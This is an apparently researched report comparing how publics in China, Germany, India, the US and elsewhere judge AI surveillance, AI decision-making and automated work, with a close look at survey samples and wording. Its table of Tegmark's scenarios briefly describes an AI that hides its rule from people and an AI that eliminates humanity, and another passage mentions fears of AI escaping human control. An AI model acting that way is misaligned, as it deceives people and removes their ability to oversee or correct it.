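# Which AI futures different publics regard as dystopian, and what their disagreement should change

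## What it means for a public to find an AI future dystopian

Researchers in many countries have asked people what they think of artificial intelligence (AI) that watches streets, makes official decisions or takes over jobs. The answers differ between countries, sometimes widely. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) found that in 2019, 67% of Chinese respondents and 38% of German respondents accepted facial recognition, which is software that matches a face in an image to an identity.

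That gap may partly reflect a difference in values, with Germans prizing privacy and Chinese people prizing order. But Genia Kostka, speaking to Freie Universität Berlin for *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), attributed the higher Chinese figure mainly to familiarity, though the survey's own regressions support this only in part. Kostka also mentioned government propaganda and a feeling that resistance is pointless. The researchers could not rule out preference falsification, in which people misstate their opinions because their real ones seem unsafe or unwelcome. So the first question about any such gap is whether people in the two countries want different societies or answer differently for some other reason.

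The other question is what should follow if the gap does reflect values. Should a company train its AI system to behave differently in Berlin and Beijing? Should an international agreement on facial recognition let each country decide? Knowing what a majority wants does not settle these questions, because a system can harm people outside the majority. Kostka and colleagues point to evidence that the Chinese state has used facial recognition to track the Uighur minority in Xinjiang.

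### A verdict on a described society

A person makes a dystopian judgment when they decide that a described society would be bad enough to reject. The description must be full enough for them to imagine living there. Disliking some features of the society is not enough, because a person can dislike parts of a society and still find the whole acceptable. Most people already dislike some features of the society they live in.

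*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve possible AI futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and everybody knows this and most people think it a good thing. A reader who would refuse to live there has judged that future dystopian, even though most of its imagined inhabitants are content. It is hard to decide whether the contented inhabitant's view or the horrified outsider's should prevail, and the same problem arises with real countries.

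Pollsters more often measure worry, which people can feel without having a particular society in mind. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and 29% in Germany, yet Germans had been less willing than Americans to accept facial recognition in 2019. The comparison is rough because the two surveys were six years apart and used different methods, but it is still a reason not to infer which AI futures people find dystopian from how worried they are. GZERO Media (2026) reported that in a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First, just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but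 those respondents could have had quite different outcomes in mind.

Expecting a future is also different from finding it dystopian. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review concentrating on North America and Europe, reports that people generally think AI is more likely to raise unemployment than to lower it. A person can expect mass unemployment and look forward to it, provided that an income comes from somewhere, or find a society without work appalling but never expect to see one.

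Distrust of whoever runs a system is the hardest thing to separate from the judgment that a future is dystopian. In an earlier Pew survey of American adults that Kostka and colleagues cite, 56% trusted law enforcement to use facial recognition responsibly, while 36% trusted companies and 18% trusted advertisers with the same technology. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether people would still object if an operator they trusted took over. This does not always work, because rule by people whom nobody can vote out is arguably part of what makes some imagined societies bad. In those cases, distrust of the operator is part of the judgment.

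### Four kinds of AI-managed society

In an AI-managed society, AI systems do much of the monitoring, deciding or producing that people and institutions do now. The surveys cover four kinds of AI-managed society.

The first is pervasive monitoring, where cameras and software identify people and record what they do. This includes questions about facial recognition and about social credit systems, the Chinese schemes in which governments or companies record people's conduct and reward or penalize it. The second is decision-making or government by AI, which ranges from software that ranks job applicants to Tegmark's benevolent dictator. The third is an economy with little human work. One version is Tegmark's "Egalitarian Utopia", which has a guaranteed income and no private property. Pollsters, however, tend to ask about lost jobs and seldom about what people would live on or do all day.

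In the last kind, people give up some freedom in return for protection. In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, a surveillance state run by humans prevents superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, by banning certain AI research. Someone frightened enough of AI might choose that society, which is one more reason to distinguish worrying about AI from judging a future dystopian.

Concerns about monitoring overlap with concerns about giving up freedom for security, since a camera network can raise either issue depending on how the researcher frames the question. The framing can also change which country looks most wary. Among respondents in China, the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, Germans were the least accepting of facial recognition, but Americans were the least accepting of video surveillance. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, included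 a question on whether governments should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas. Kostka and colleagues report that 43% of respondents in China answered "definitely", compared with 35% in the United Kingdom, 26% in Germany and 23% in the United States.

Few surveys use the word "dystopian" or ask people to judge a description of a whole society. Dreksler and colleagues sort the survey findings into six themes: awareness and use, general attitudes, risks and benefits, regulation, specific applications, and differences between groups of people. Most of the evidence on dystopian judgments is therefore indirect, and researchers have to infer what people would reject from their answers about what they accept, fear or want governments to regulate.

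That inference can be wrong in either direction. A German who "somewhat opposes" facial recognition may find a country full of it irritating but otherwise fine. A Chinese respondent who accepts it may have been thinking of unlocking a phone, the use that people in the four-country survey had encountered most often, and might recoil from a state that uses it to follow everyone everywhere. Dreksler and colleagues judged existing polls about AI risks "not particularly useful yet" for understanding public opinion.

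Research on imagined futures comes closer to addressing whole societies. Dreksler and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of fiction and non-fiction about AI, which identified four recurring hopes (immortality, ease, gratification and dominance) and four fears (dehumanisation, obsolescence, uprising and displacement). One person could see ease in the same economy where another sees obsolescence. But Cave and Dihal studied the work of authors, who are not a representative sample of any public.

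### Who would use these judgments

The people who build AI systems are one group with a use for them. An alignment target is whatever an AI system's makers are trying to align it with, such as its user's instructions, a set of principles, or some combination of many people's values. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes how the problem is commonly divided in two. Engineers have to find out how to make an AI reliably adopt any goal, and somebody has to pick the goal. Picking it takes more than naming an ideal such as fairness, which hardly anyone opposes but people understand differently. Somebody must spell out the ideal in detail and then turn the details into training material.

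Someone must choose what an AI system should be aligned with, because the options lead to different results in fairly ordinary cases. Suppose a city official asks an AI system to plan a camera network that will track every resident. A system aligned with its user's instructions would draw up the plan, while one aligned with privacy principles would object. If the system is aligned with the residents' own values, the result may depend on the city. If nobody chooses, the values implicit in the training data and methods would determine the result by accident.

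AI companies currently make most of the decisions about how AI models behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, a document that states how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec. This result is only partly reassuring, because every participant had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. The company also acknowledged that some disagreements reflect cultural divides "where no single default will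 satisfy everyone".

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes finding out what people want from deciding what the target should be. Surveys are evidence of what people want, but setting a target also requires an argument about whose wishes count and how much. Großmann adds that the target can move, because people who live among AI systems may come to accept things they would once have refused.

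Governments can also use these judgments in global AI governance, which means the rules, agreements and institutions that apply to AI across national borders, such as a treaty banning some use of AI or a shared safety standard. If every public rejected the same futures, a common ban on them would be fairly easy to defend. But where one public welcomes what another rejects, a common rule overrides one of them. Kostka and colleagues concluded that their results raise doubts about whether a global regulatory response is feasible.

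People do not seem to object to international AI rules as such, but they trust some regulators more than others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which respondents judged packages of AI rules that varied in several features at once. They tended to prefer international collaboration to national authority, and safety to innovation, though the strength of both preferences varied by country. Poushter and colleagues found that, across 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

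### Who answered, and what an average conceals

How well a figure describes a country depends on how the researchers found their respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew comes close to this with its American panel by drawing home addresses at random and inviting people by post, though it cannot know who will agree to join. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, for instance by clicking on an advertisement or joining a website that pays for completed surveys. The facial recognition survey used an opt-in sample recruited through apps and mobile websites, and the researchers set quotas so that the group would resemble each country's internet users.

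Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three probability samples and three opt-in samples in the United States, each of about 5,000 adults who were asked the same questions, with high-quality government data on matters such as voting, health and work. The probability samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. If errors in other countries are of similar size, sampling alone probably did not produce the 29-point gap between China and Germany, but it could easily have produced the gap between the United Kingdom (50%) and the United States (48%).

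Opt-in polls may get the overall level of approval about right, but they measure rare attitudes badly. Some people rush through these surveys for the reward and answer "yes" to nearly everything, and Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the state of polling warns that fraudsters now use AI to fake responses in bulk. Only 9% of the Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition, and relatively few careless or fake answers could distort a figure that small.

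Nine percent of China's internet users would still be tens of millions of people, and "China accepts facial recognition" leaves them out. Germany's 38% acceptance figure is also misleading on its own, because even in this most sceptical of the four countries, more respondents accepted the technology than opposed it (31%) or were neutral (31%). National averages also hide divisions by age and by party. In Israel, Poushter and colleagues report, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. That gap is wider than the gap between China and Germany on facial recognition.

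The choice of a measure comes first, because a survey that asks only whether people are worried can't show whether they would judge a society dystopian, however good its sample. With a suitable measure, one can read the evidence on monitoring, AI decisions, work and freedom, and see where countries answer differently. The next step is to check whether familiarity, fear, translation or recruitment produced each difference. Even a difference that passes this check may deserve little weight, since people may have approved of a system without knowing what it does, or because its burdens fall on others. The questions of what an AI company should train its systems to do, and which rules should hold in every country, come last.

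## Choosing questions and samples that reveal which futures people reject

Most internationally comparable data on attitudes to AI come from questions about how people feel about it in general. Researchers can learn more about which futures people would reject by asking them to choose between descriptions of possible societies, or to explain their fears in their own words. But the largest efforts of either kind have reached only volunteers, so researchers have to choose between a representative sample and questions that better show what people would reject.

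### General mood questions

In the 25-country survey that Poushter and colleagues ran in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. Reporting only the 34% therefore leaves out most of the answers. Each median is the figure for the middle country on that answer, so the three do not add up to 100, and Greece counts as much as India. Concern was most common in the United States and Italy (50% each), Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%), and least common in South Korea (16%), India (19%) and Israel (21%).

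Pew's samples are good. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in nationally representative surveys, by phone in 13 countries and face to face in ten, including Brazil, India and Nigeria. In Australia and the United States, it used panels recruited by probability methods.

Face-to-face interviews also reach people who know very little about AI. In India, only 46% of adults had heard at least a little about it, yet about 74% answered the question about concern and excitement. More than a quarter of Indian adults must therefore have given an opinion without reporting that they had heard anything about AI. The remaining quarter or so gave no answer, which makes India's figure for concern lower than it would be among only those who answered.

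In South Korea, 61% of people chose the answer "equally concerned and excited." Someone who dreads mass surveillance and longs for better medicine would choose it, and so would someone with no strong feelings either way. The 16% figure for South Korea is therefore weak evidence that few people there fear a particular AI future.

Gallup ran into the same difficulty while drafting questions on AI for its 2026 World Poll, which will cover more than 140 countries. In November and December 2025, local interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to explain how they understood the draft questions and arrived at their answers, a method called cognitive interviewing. One question asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Lau and Nugroho report in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the question got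 people talking but that many would not choose. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A British participant had little worry for themselves but did worry about jobs, especially for people early in their careers. Neither answer would be accurate for someone like that, and their worry about other people is the part of their view that matters most for judging a society.

Gallup replaced the choice with separate yes/no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry. The market research company Ipsos (2026) also asks about feelings separately in its annual AI Monitor. In March and April 2026, it asked 23,532 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous and whether they made them excited. On average, 50% were nervous and 51% were excited. Canadians and Australians were the most likely to be nervous (67% each), and Israelis (30%)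 and Japanese (31%) the least likely. Excitement ranged from 83% in China to 26% in Canada.

Asking about nervousness and excitement separately shows that many people feel both. In India, 63% were nervous and 79% were excited, so at least 42% were both. In Japan, 31% were nervous and 47% were excited, so at least 22% agreed with neither statement. Pew's middle category would have combined people who agreed with both statements and people who agreed with neither.

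The question format affects whether younger or older people look more worried. Poushter and colleagues found that older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. In the Ipsos survey, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%). Both findings can be true, since a young person who is nervous but more excited would not count as mainly concerned.

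The Ipsos samples are weaker than Pew's. Ipsos interviews people online, about 1,000 in each of 15 countries and about 500 in each of the others. It considers 17 of the samples representative of adults under 75. The other 15, which include those from Brazil, China and India, are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Ipsos advises reading their results as the views of the more "connected" part of the population.

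The first World Poll results on AI came out on 22 September 2026 and cover 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across them. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 23 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, however, more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited. The two organisations surveyed different sets of countries about a year apart, but opinion is unlikely to have reversed so completely in that time. Question wording probably explains a good part of the difference.

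Gallup's definition of AI may be another reason. In test interviews, most people asked what AI meant to them talked about chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused participants, so Gallup used one that lists common uses (writing text, creating images, audio and video, answering questions) and names tools familiar in each country. That should make the answers easier to compare. But someone who has just heard AI described as a writing tool is unlikely to be thinking about police cameras or automated benefit decisions.

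In the Gallup results, among adults who had heard of AI, majorities in 25 countries expected it to improve their daily lives, but Chalfant reports majorities in only 18 expecting a positive impact on their country. People can evidently be more hopeful for themselves than for their society. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that the countries more negative than positive were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that stress from people's wider circumstances may shape their reaction to AI, and that the data cannot separate the two. Answers to a question about mood can therefore reflect a war as well as views of AI.

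Mood questions are better for tracking change within one country, because the wording and its flaws stay the same. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reprints Pew's American series, in which the share of people who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026. Ipsos likewise found that almost all of the rise in nervousness since 2022 came in the first year, around the release of ChatGPT. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is growing in some of the 37 countries in Pew's newer international survey and is especially widespread in high-income countries.

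Asking about particular tasks shows somewhat more clearly what people would refuse. Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with having various tasks done primarily by AI. On average, 66% were comfortable with AI helping to take restaurant orders, 48% with AI diagnosing their illnesses and 47% with AI screening job applicants. General nervousness about AI predicts these answers poorly. Indians were among the most nervous people in the survey, yet 76% of them were comfortable with AI screening job applicants. In France, where nervousness was about average, only 18% were. Ipsos gives no Chinese results, however, for AI-made political advertisements or AI in national defence.

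### Choices between described societies

Each of the twelve scenarios in Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes a whole society, or the absence of one, so people can accept or reject it. The table paraphrases Conn's summaries. "Cyborgs" are people merged with machines, and "uploads" are human minds running on computers.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because property rights protect them |
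| Benevolent Dictator | An AI openly runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads live in peace with a guaranteed income and no property |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only to stop anyone from building another, and technology stagnates |
| Protector God | A nearly all-powerful AI makes people happy but hides so well that many doubt it exists |
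| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use its inventions and wealth for good or ill |
| Conquerors | AI decides that humans are a threat or a nuisance and gets rid of them |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who come to see them as worthy children |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans research that could lead to superintelligence |
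| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological way of life, like that of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out from other causes before it builds a superintelligence |

Comparing a person's answers across scenarios can reveal what they object to. In both "Benevolent Dictator" and "Protector God", a powerful AI looks after people, but everybody knows about it only in "Benevolent Dictator". Someone who would accept the dictator but refuse the hidden protector presumably cares about not being deceived. In both "Gatekeeper" and "1984", nobody can build a new superintelligence. Someone who could live with the gatekeeper but not with the police state in "1984" objects to how humans would enforce the ban, and perhaps not to the ban itself.

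In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) reported on the first 14,866 people to answer a questionnaire accompanying the book. The questions covered which of the twelve scenarios they preferred, whether they wanted superintelligence to exist, who should control it and whether life should spread into the cosmos.

Asking people for their favourite future reveals little about which ones they reject. A reader who picks "Egalitarian Utopia" may find six of the other eleven tolerable or be horrified by all of them. The names also bias the answers, since few people would like a society called "1984" and the word "utopia" is an endorsement. The description of "Zookeeper" even includes the inhabitants' unhappiness.

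Tegmark's 14,866 respondents do not represent any public either, because they selected themselves. They had come across a book about superintelligence, or the website of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and were interested enough to fill in a questionnaire. A random sample of that size would usually have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that figure covers only chance variation in random sampling, so it does not account for self-selection. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would not help. Weighting could match them to a country's population by age and sex, but they would still be people who had sought out the subject. The website also published the running results beside its invitation to take part, so later visitors could see what earlier ones had chosen.

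A pollster could fix much of this by giving the societies neutral names, describing an ordinary day in each, and asking a probability sample whether they would accept living there or refuse. Half the respondents might read about a camera network that an elected council can switch off, and half about the same network without the council. If refusals were much more common in the second group, control over the operator would be part of what people were judging. The seven-country experiment described earlier used a similar design for packages of AI rules. However, long descriptions are hard to translate, and people may not know how they would feel about a life they have never led.

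### Open interviews

A questionnaire can only cover futures that its designers thought of. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to an interview during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude asked each person a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. It interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages.

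The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and later asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the person's vision or values. The second question is closer to asking about dystopia than any in the Pew or Ipsos surveys, though answers could range from a small annoyance to a ruined society. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one interview could count towards several. The most common worry was unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%). About 7% raised existential risk, such as AI escaping human control.

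The regions differed most clearly in what they worried about. In Western Europe, 17% raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia. Governance worries came up in 18% of North American interviews and 12% of East Asian ones. East Asians more often mentioned a decline in independent thinking (18%) and a loss of meaning (13%).

These categories are broad. "Surveillance and privacy" covers both authoritarian control and the commercial use of personal data. Anthropic illustrates it with a Dutch office worker who disliked the idea of AI built for "ads, spying, and bland output". "Governance" means worry about missing laws, unclear liability and weak democratic oversight. Government by AI fits better under loss of autonomy, which includes AI making decisions without oversight.

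Anthropic also rated each person's overall attitude to AI. Its regional chart is easy to misread because the bars are labeled "AI sentiment" but show negative sentiment. Western Europe, with the longest bar (35.6%), was therefore the most negative region, and Sub-Saharan Africa (24.2%) was the least. The bars probably also include people whose attitude was neutral, since the average bar (33%) and the share of all interviewees who were positive (67%) add up to 100%.

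North America and East Asia came out level on mood, at 34.5% each. But North Americans were 50% more likely to raise governance, while East Asians put more weight on what AI might do to their own minds and sense of purpose. Open answers can reveal this kind of difference, which a question about concern and excitement would miss.

The percentages deserve less trust. Everyone interviewed used Claude and, as Anthropic acknowledges, had found enough value in AI to keep using it. The sample leaves out people who refuse to use AI, some of whom may hold the strongest dystopian judgments. The interviewer also asked people what they hoped for, then what developments would go against those hopes, which may have steered them towards the downsides of what they had just wished for. Claude both held the conversations and sorted them, so if it tended to misread answers in a particular language, that could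 look like a regional difference.

The 93% of East Asian interviewees who did not mention surveillance were not expressing approval of it, and may have been thinking about their jobs instead. The interviews are most useful for finding out which futures worry people, so that a pollster can then describe those futures to a representative sample and ask about each one directly.

### How Brazil, Germany and India change places

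The country that looks most opposed to AI can depend on the question asked. The figures below on concern come from Poushter and colleagues, and the figures on nervousness and job applicants come from Ipsos.

| Measure | Brazil | Germany | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 2025 | 48% | 29% | 19% |
| Nervous about products and services using AI, 2026 | 41% | 41% | 63% |
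| Not comfortable with AI screening job applicants, 2026 | 39% | 64% | 19% |

Brazil looks the most wary on questions about concern, India on questions about nervousness, and Germany on questions about job applicants. A journalist could cite a real survey to call any of the three the most wary.

India moves from last place to first in large part because the questions take different forms. Indians who were both nervous and excited all count towards the 63%, whereas Pew's question made them weigh one feeling against the other. Pew's figure is also low because many Indians gave no answer. Among those who did, about 26% were mainly concerned, close to the German level.

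The Ipsos figure for India may be too high as well, because some people answer "yes" to nearly everything. In the same survey, 67% of Indians agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 63% agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check the tools' work. At least 30% must have agreed with both statements, although they more or less contradict each other. In Brazil and Germany, the percentages are low enough that possibly nobody agreed with both.

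Brazil is harder to explain. Subtracting nervousness from excitement in the Ipsos data roughly approximates Pew's question, and on that measure Brazilians (+11 points) were more positive than Germans (−4), the reverse of Pew's order. The difference between asking one question and asking two therefore cannot fully explain the results. The samples may be part of the reason, since Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face and Ipsos reached a better-connected group online. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in about half of Pew's countries, people with less education, whom online samples tend to miss, were more likely to be mainly concerned. Brazilians may also feel differently about AI products they can choose to buy than about the spread of AI through daily life, and opinion may have shifted in the year between the surveys.

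Of the nine figures, the 64% of Germans who were not comfortable with AI screening job applicants comes closest to a rejection. It concerns a specific use of AI, and Ipsos considers its German sample representative of adults under 75. Germans' answers also varied by use, since 51% were comfortable with AI helping to take restaurant orders. But Ipsos did not ask whether they would refuse to live in a country where AI screened every job application.

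## Comparing attitudes to AI surveillance

Asked in 2019 about facial recognition in general, Chinese respondents were far more accepting than German respondents. The two publics differed much less, and sometimes not at all, on who should run such a system or under what rules. Most of this evidence comes from fieldwork between 2017 and 2020, before chatbots made AI a common topic of conversation. Newer cross-national data are only starting to appear.

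### Facial recognition in four countries

In August and September 2019, a Berlin firm surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US for Kostka and colleagues. It recruited them through more than 100 apps, which offered vouchers, premium content or small payments in return. People learned the topic only after opting in, which should have limited the number who took part because they cared about it. The researchers dropped the 8% who had never heard of facial recognition, so their percentages cover only the 6,099 who had.

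The main question was whether respondents accepted or opposed the technology in general, on a five-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly accept". In the table, "accept" combines the two most favourable answers. Further questions covered particular uses and operators.

| Share of respondents who | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
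| Neither accept nor oppose it | 25% | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| Oppose it | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept private use | 71% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| Accept central government as operator | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
| Accept private companies as operators | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Accept a public–private partnership as operator | 53% | 58% | 51% | 48% |

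The gap in acceptance between China and Germany is 38 points for private use, which here seems to mean people's own use of the technology, and 13 points for government use. Chinese answers to the general question are close to those on private use, so many respondents were probably thinking of phones and payment apps. Acceptance of government use was 20 points lower than acceptance of private use in China, but 5 points higher in Germany. Americans were about as wary of government use as Germans were. The 13-point gap is therefore a better starting point for judging which publics would reject a state that tracks faces than the better-known 29-point gap on the general question, which mixes attitudes to government surveillance with attitudes to personal devices.

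Few people in China or Germany accepted private companies as operators of the technology. Yet 58% of Germans accepted a partnership between government and business, even though only 38% accepted the technology in general. Some may have chosen the operator they disliked least. Kostka and colleagues also suspect that people know little about how these systems come about, since private companies help provide almost all state surveillance technology.

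### Convenience, security and surveillance

The researchers ran a separate regression for each country to find out what was associated with acceptance. The results are odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 for a belief means that people who held it had twice the odds of being more accepting as otherwise similar people who did not. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

Beliefs about what the technology does best predicted whether people accepted it. People who thought it more reliable than other ways of checking identity were more accepting in every country, with ratios from 1.83 in Germany to 2.70 in the US. People who expected it to improve security were also more accepting, with ratios of 3.01 in Germany, 2.3 in the US and 2.0 in the UK. The Chinese ratio is printed as 1.0, which would mean no difference, although the researchers count China among the countries where the link was positive. Expecting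 convenience predicted acceptance everywhere except Germany. In all four countries, people who expected privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting.

Personal circumstances mattered less, and in no consistent direction. High earners were more accepting than low earners in China, the UK and the US, but in Germany their odds of accepting the technology were 41% lower. Kostka mainly attributes the Chinese figure to familiarity, but the evidence for this is also mixed. Freie Universität Berlin reports that about 78% of the Chinese respondents had knowingly encountered facial recognition, compared with 45% of the Germans. In China and the US, people who often used it privately were more accepting, but they may have used it often because they liked it. In Germany, people who encountered it more often in public were less accepting.

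Kostka and colleagues concluded that people in these countries think first of convenience and security rather than surveillance and control. Their data support a narrower claim, because respondents chose from a list of six possible consequences (convenience, privacy violation, efficiency, discrimination, security and surveillance), and their answers cannot show what would have come to mind unprompted. A majority expected more surveillance. This expectation had no significant link to acceptance in the UK or the US, but it was associated with lower acceptance in China and higher acceptance in Germany. Perhaps some Germans understood "surveillance" to mean safer streets.

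Critics who call a country dystopian because its face-matching cameras make it a surveillance society may be telling its residents something they already know. The residents may have weighed the surveillance and found it tolerable, or they may have judged a useful tool without considering the society that many such tools would create. Another Chinese survey, cited by Kostka and colleagues, makes the second explanation more plausible. Of 6,100 citizens, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% wanted the option of traditional identification instead of facial recognition. People can like paying with their face and still want the option to refuse, which pervasive monitoring would remove.

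Some respondents were presumably judging ordinary cameras, which they had mistaken for facial recognition. A fifth of the Germans said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, but only one German station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it out by 2019.

Living under a surveillance state does not reliably turn people against facial recognition either. In the former East Germany, 9% strongly opposed it, compared with 15% in the former West. Kostka told Freie Universität Berlin that many eastern Germans hope it will bring order and stability. The survey had only 172 eastern respondents outside Berlin, so this is suggestive at best. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023), a later paper, drew on interviews as well as survey answers and concentrated on official use in public places. It reports that awareness of a country's history of surveillance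 shapes views, that trust in government institutions raises acceptance, and that privacy concerns have the largest influence in all four countries. Privacy evidently matters more to people when they are asked about use by the state.

### Purposes and limits

People who accept a technology for one purpose often refuse it for another. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 poll of 4,109 British adults, 49% supported police use of facial recognition with appropriate safeguards, but 67% opposed its use in schools and 61% on public transport. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, describes a 2024 American study by Boudreaux and colleagues on tracking people through their mobile phones. Almost 70% of respondents supported tracking someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more opposed than supported tracking people at protests, public events or voting locations. The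 same software could be used in each case, so these respondents were judging what the authorities would do with it.

Ipsos' *Global Public Opinion on Government Use of AI and Facial Recognition* (2019) specifies both who uses the technology and why, and it covers many countries outside China and the West. Ipsos surveyed about 19,100 adults online in 26 countries for the World Economic Forum in May and June 2019. Respondents chose one of three views on their government's use of AI and facial recognition to maintain order: allow it as much as necessary, even if people have to sacrifice their privacy; allow it only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation; or ban it entirely. The table shows the results for ten of the countries.

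| Country | As much as needed | Only under strict regulation | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 32% | 59% | 10% |
| Sweden | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| Brazil | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| South Korea | 18% | 73% | 9% |
| Poland | 17% | 60% | 23% |
| Germany | 17% | 59% | 24% |
| China | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| United States | 16% | 64% | 20% |
| South Africa | 13% | 67% | 20% |
| Japan | 10% | 71% | 19% |

In the Ipsos survey, Chinese respondents were no keener than Germans on unlimited use and only 6 points less likely to want a ban. A change of opinion is unlikely to explain the difference from Kostka and colleagues' results, because their survey began less than three months after Ipsos finished interviewing. The make-up of Ipsos's Chinese sample probably doesn't explain it either. The sample leans towards better-off people, as in the AI Monitor, and high earners in Kostka and colleagues' Chinese sample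 were more accepting than low earners, so this would tend to raise acceptance. The wording is a more likely explanation. Ipsos mentioned the loss of privacy and offered regulated use as a middle option, which two-thirds of Chinese respondents chose. Those respondents could have answered "somewhat accept" to Kostka and colleagues' question.

The results do not divide neatly between East and West. Swedes were almost as likely as Indians to favour unlimited use. Japan had the lowest support for unlimited use of all 26 countries, and Japanese respondents were twice as likely as South Koreans to want a ban. Bans were least popular in Peru (6%) and Malaysia (7%), and most popular in Germany and Poland. Results from the smaller samples are less certain. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people each in Sweden, India, Poland, South Korea and South Africa, and gives a margin of 5 points for samples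 of that size.

In all 26 countries in the Ipsos data, more than half of respondents chose the middle answer, so outright refusal and unconditional approval were both minority views. But the middle answer could cover very different societies. A German who wants "strict regulations" may have a judge's warrant in mind, while someone elsewhere may be content with an internal police rule.

### Cameras, e-mail and secret files

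The World Values Survey (2023) asked separately whether a government should have the right to keep people under video surveillance in public areas, to monitor e-mails and other information exchanged on the internet, and to collect information about anyone in the country without their knowledge. On video surveillance, 43% of respondents in China answered "definitely", nearly double the 23% in the United States. Another 39% of Chinese respondents answered "probably", 11% "probably not" and 7% "definitely not".

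In the World Values Survey (2024) data file, 44% of American respondents answered "probably", 22% "probably not" and 11% "definitely not". Combining "definitely" and "probably", approval was 82% in China and about two-thirds in the US. The two countries were less than 4 points apart on "definitely not", the answer one would expect from people who find a watched society intolerable, but differed far more in how firmly people approved.

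None of the three questions mentions AI, and people who answered them were probably thinking of ordinary cameras. The American and Chinese surveys also differed in date and method. Americans answered online or by phone in April and May 2017, and Chinese respondents answered in person between July and October 2018, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science institute that archives survey data. People may be less willing to criticise government surveillance to an interviewer in person.

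Approval of street cameras is also a poor guide to approval of other kinds of surveillance. *Comparing public support for digital surveillance policies in 50 countries* (Jin, Guo and Lu, 2024) used World Values Survey answers from 75,721 people to test cultural, institutional and informational explanations for support. Cultural factors had consistent effects for both video and internet surveillance. The effects of institutional factors depended on how much people in a country trusted their political system, and the effects of information differed between video and internet surveillance. The cultural result gives some support to the idea that national differences come from values, but it is a statistical association that could have other explanations.

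### Social credit and the people who object

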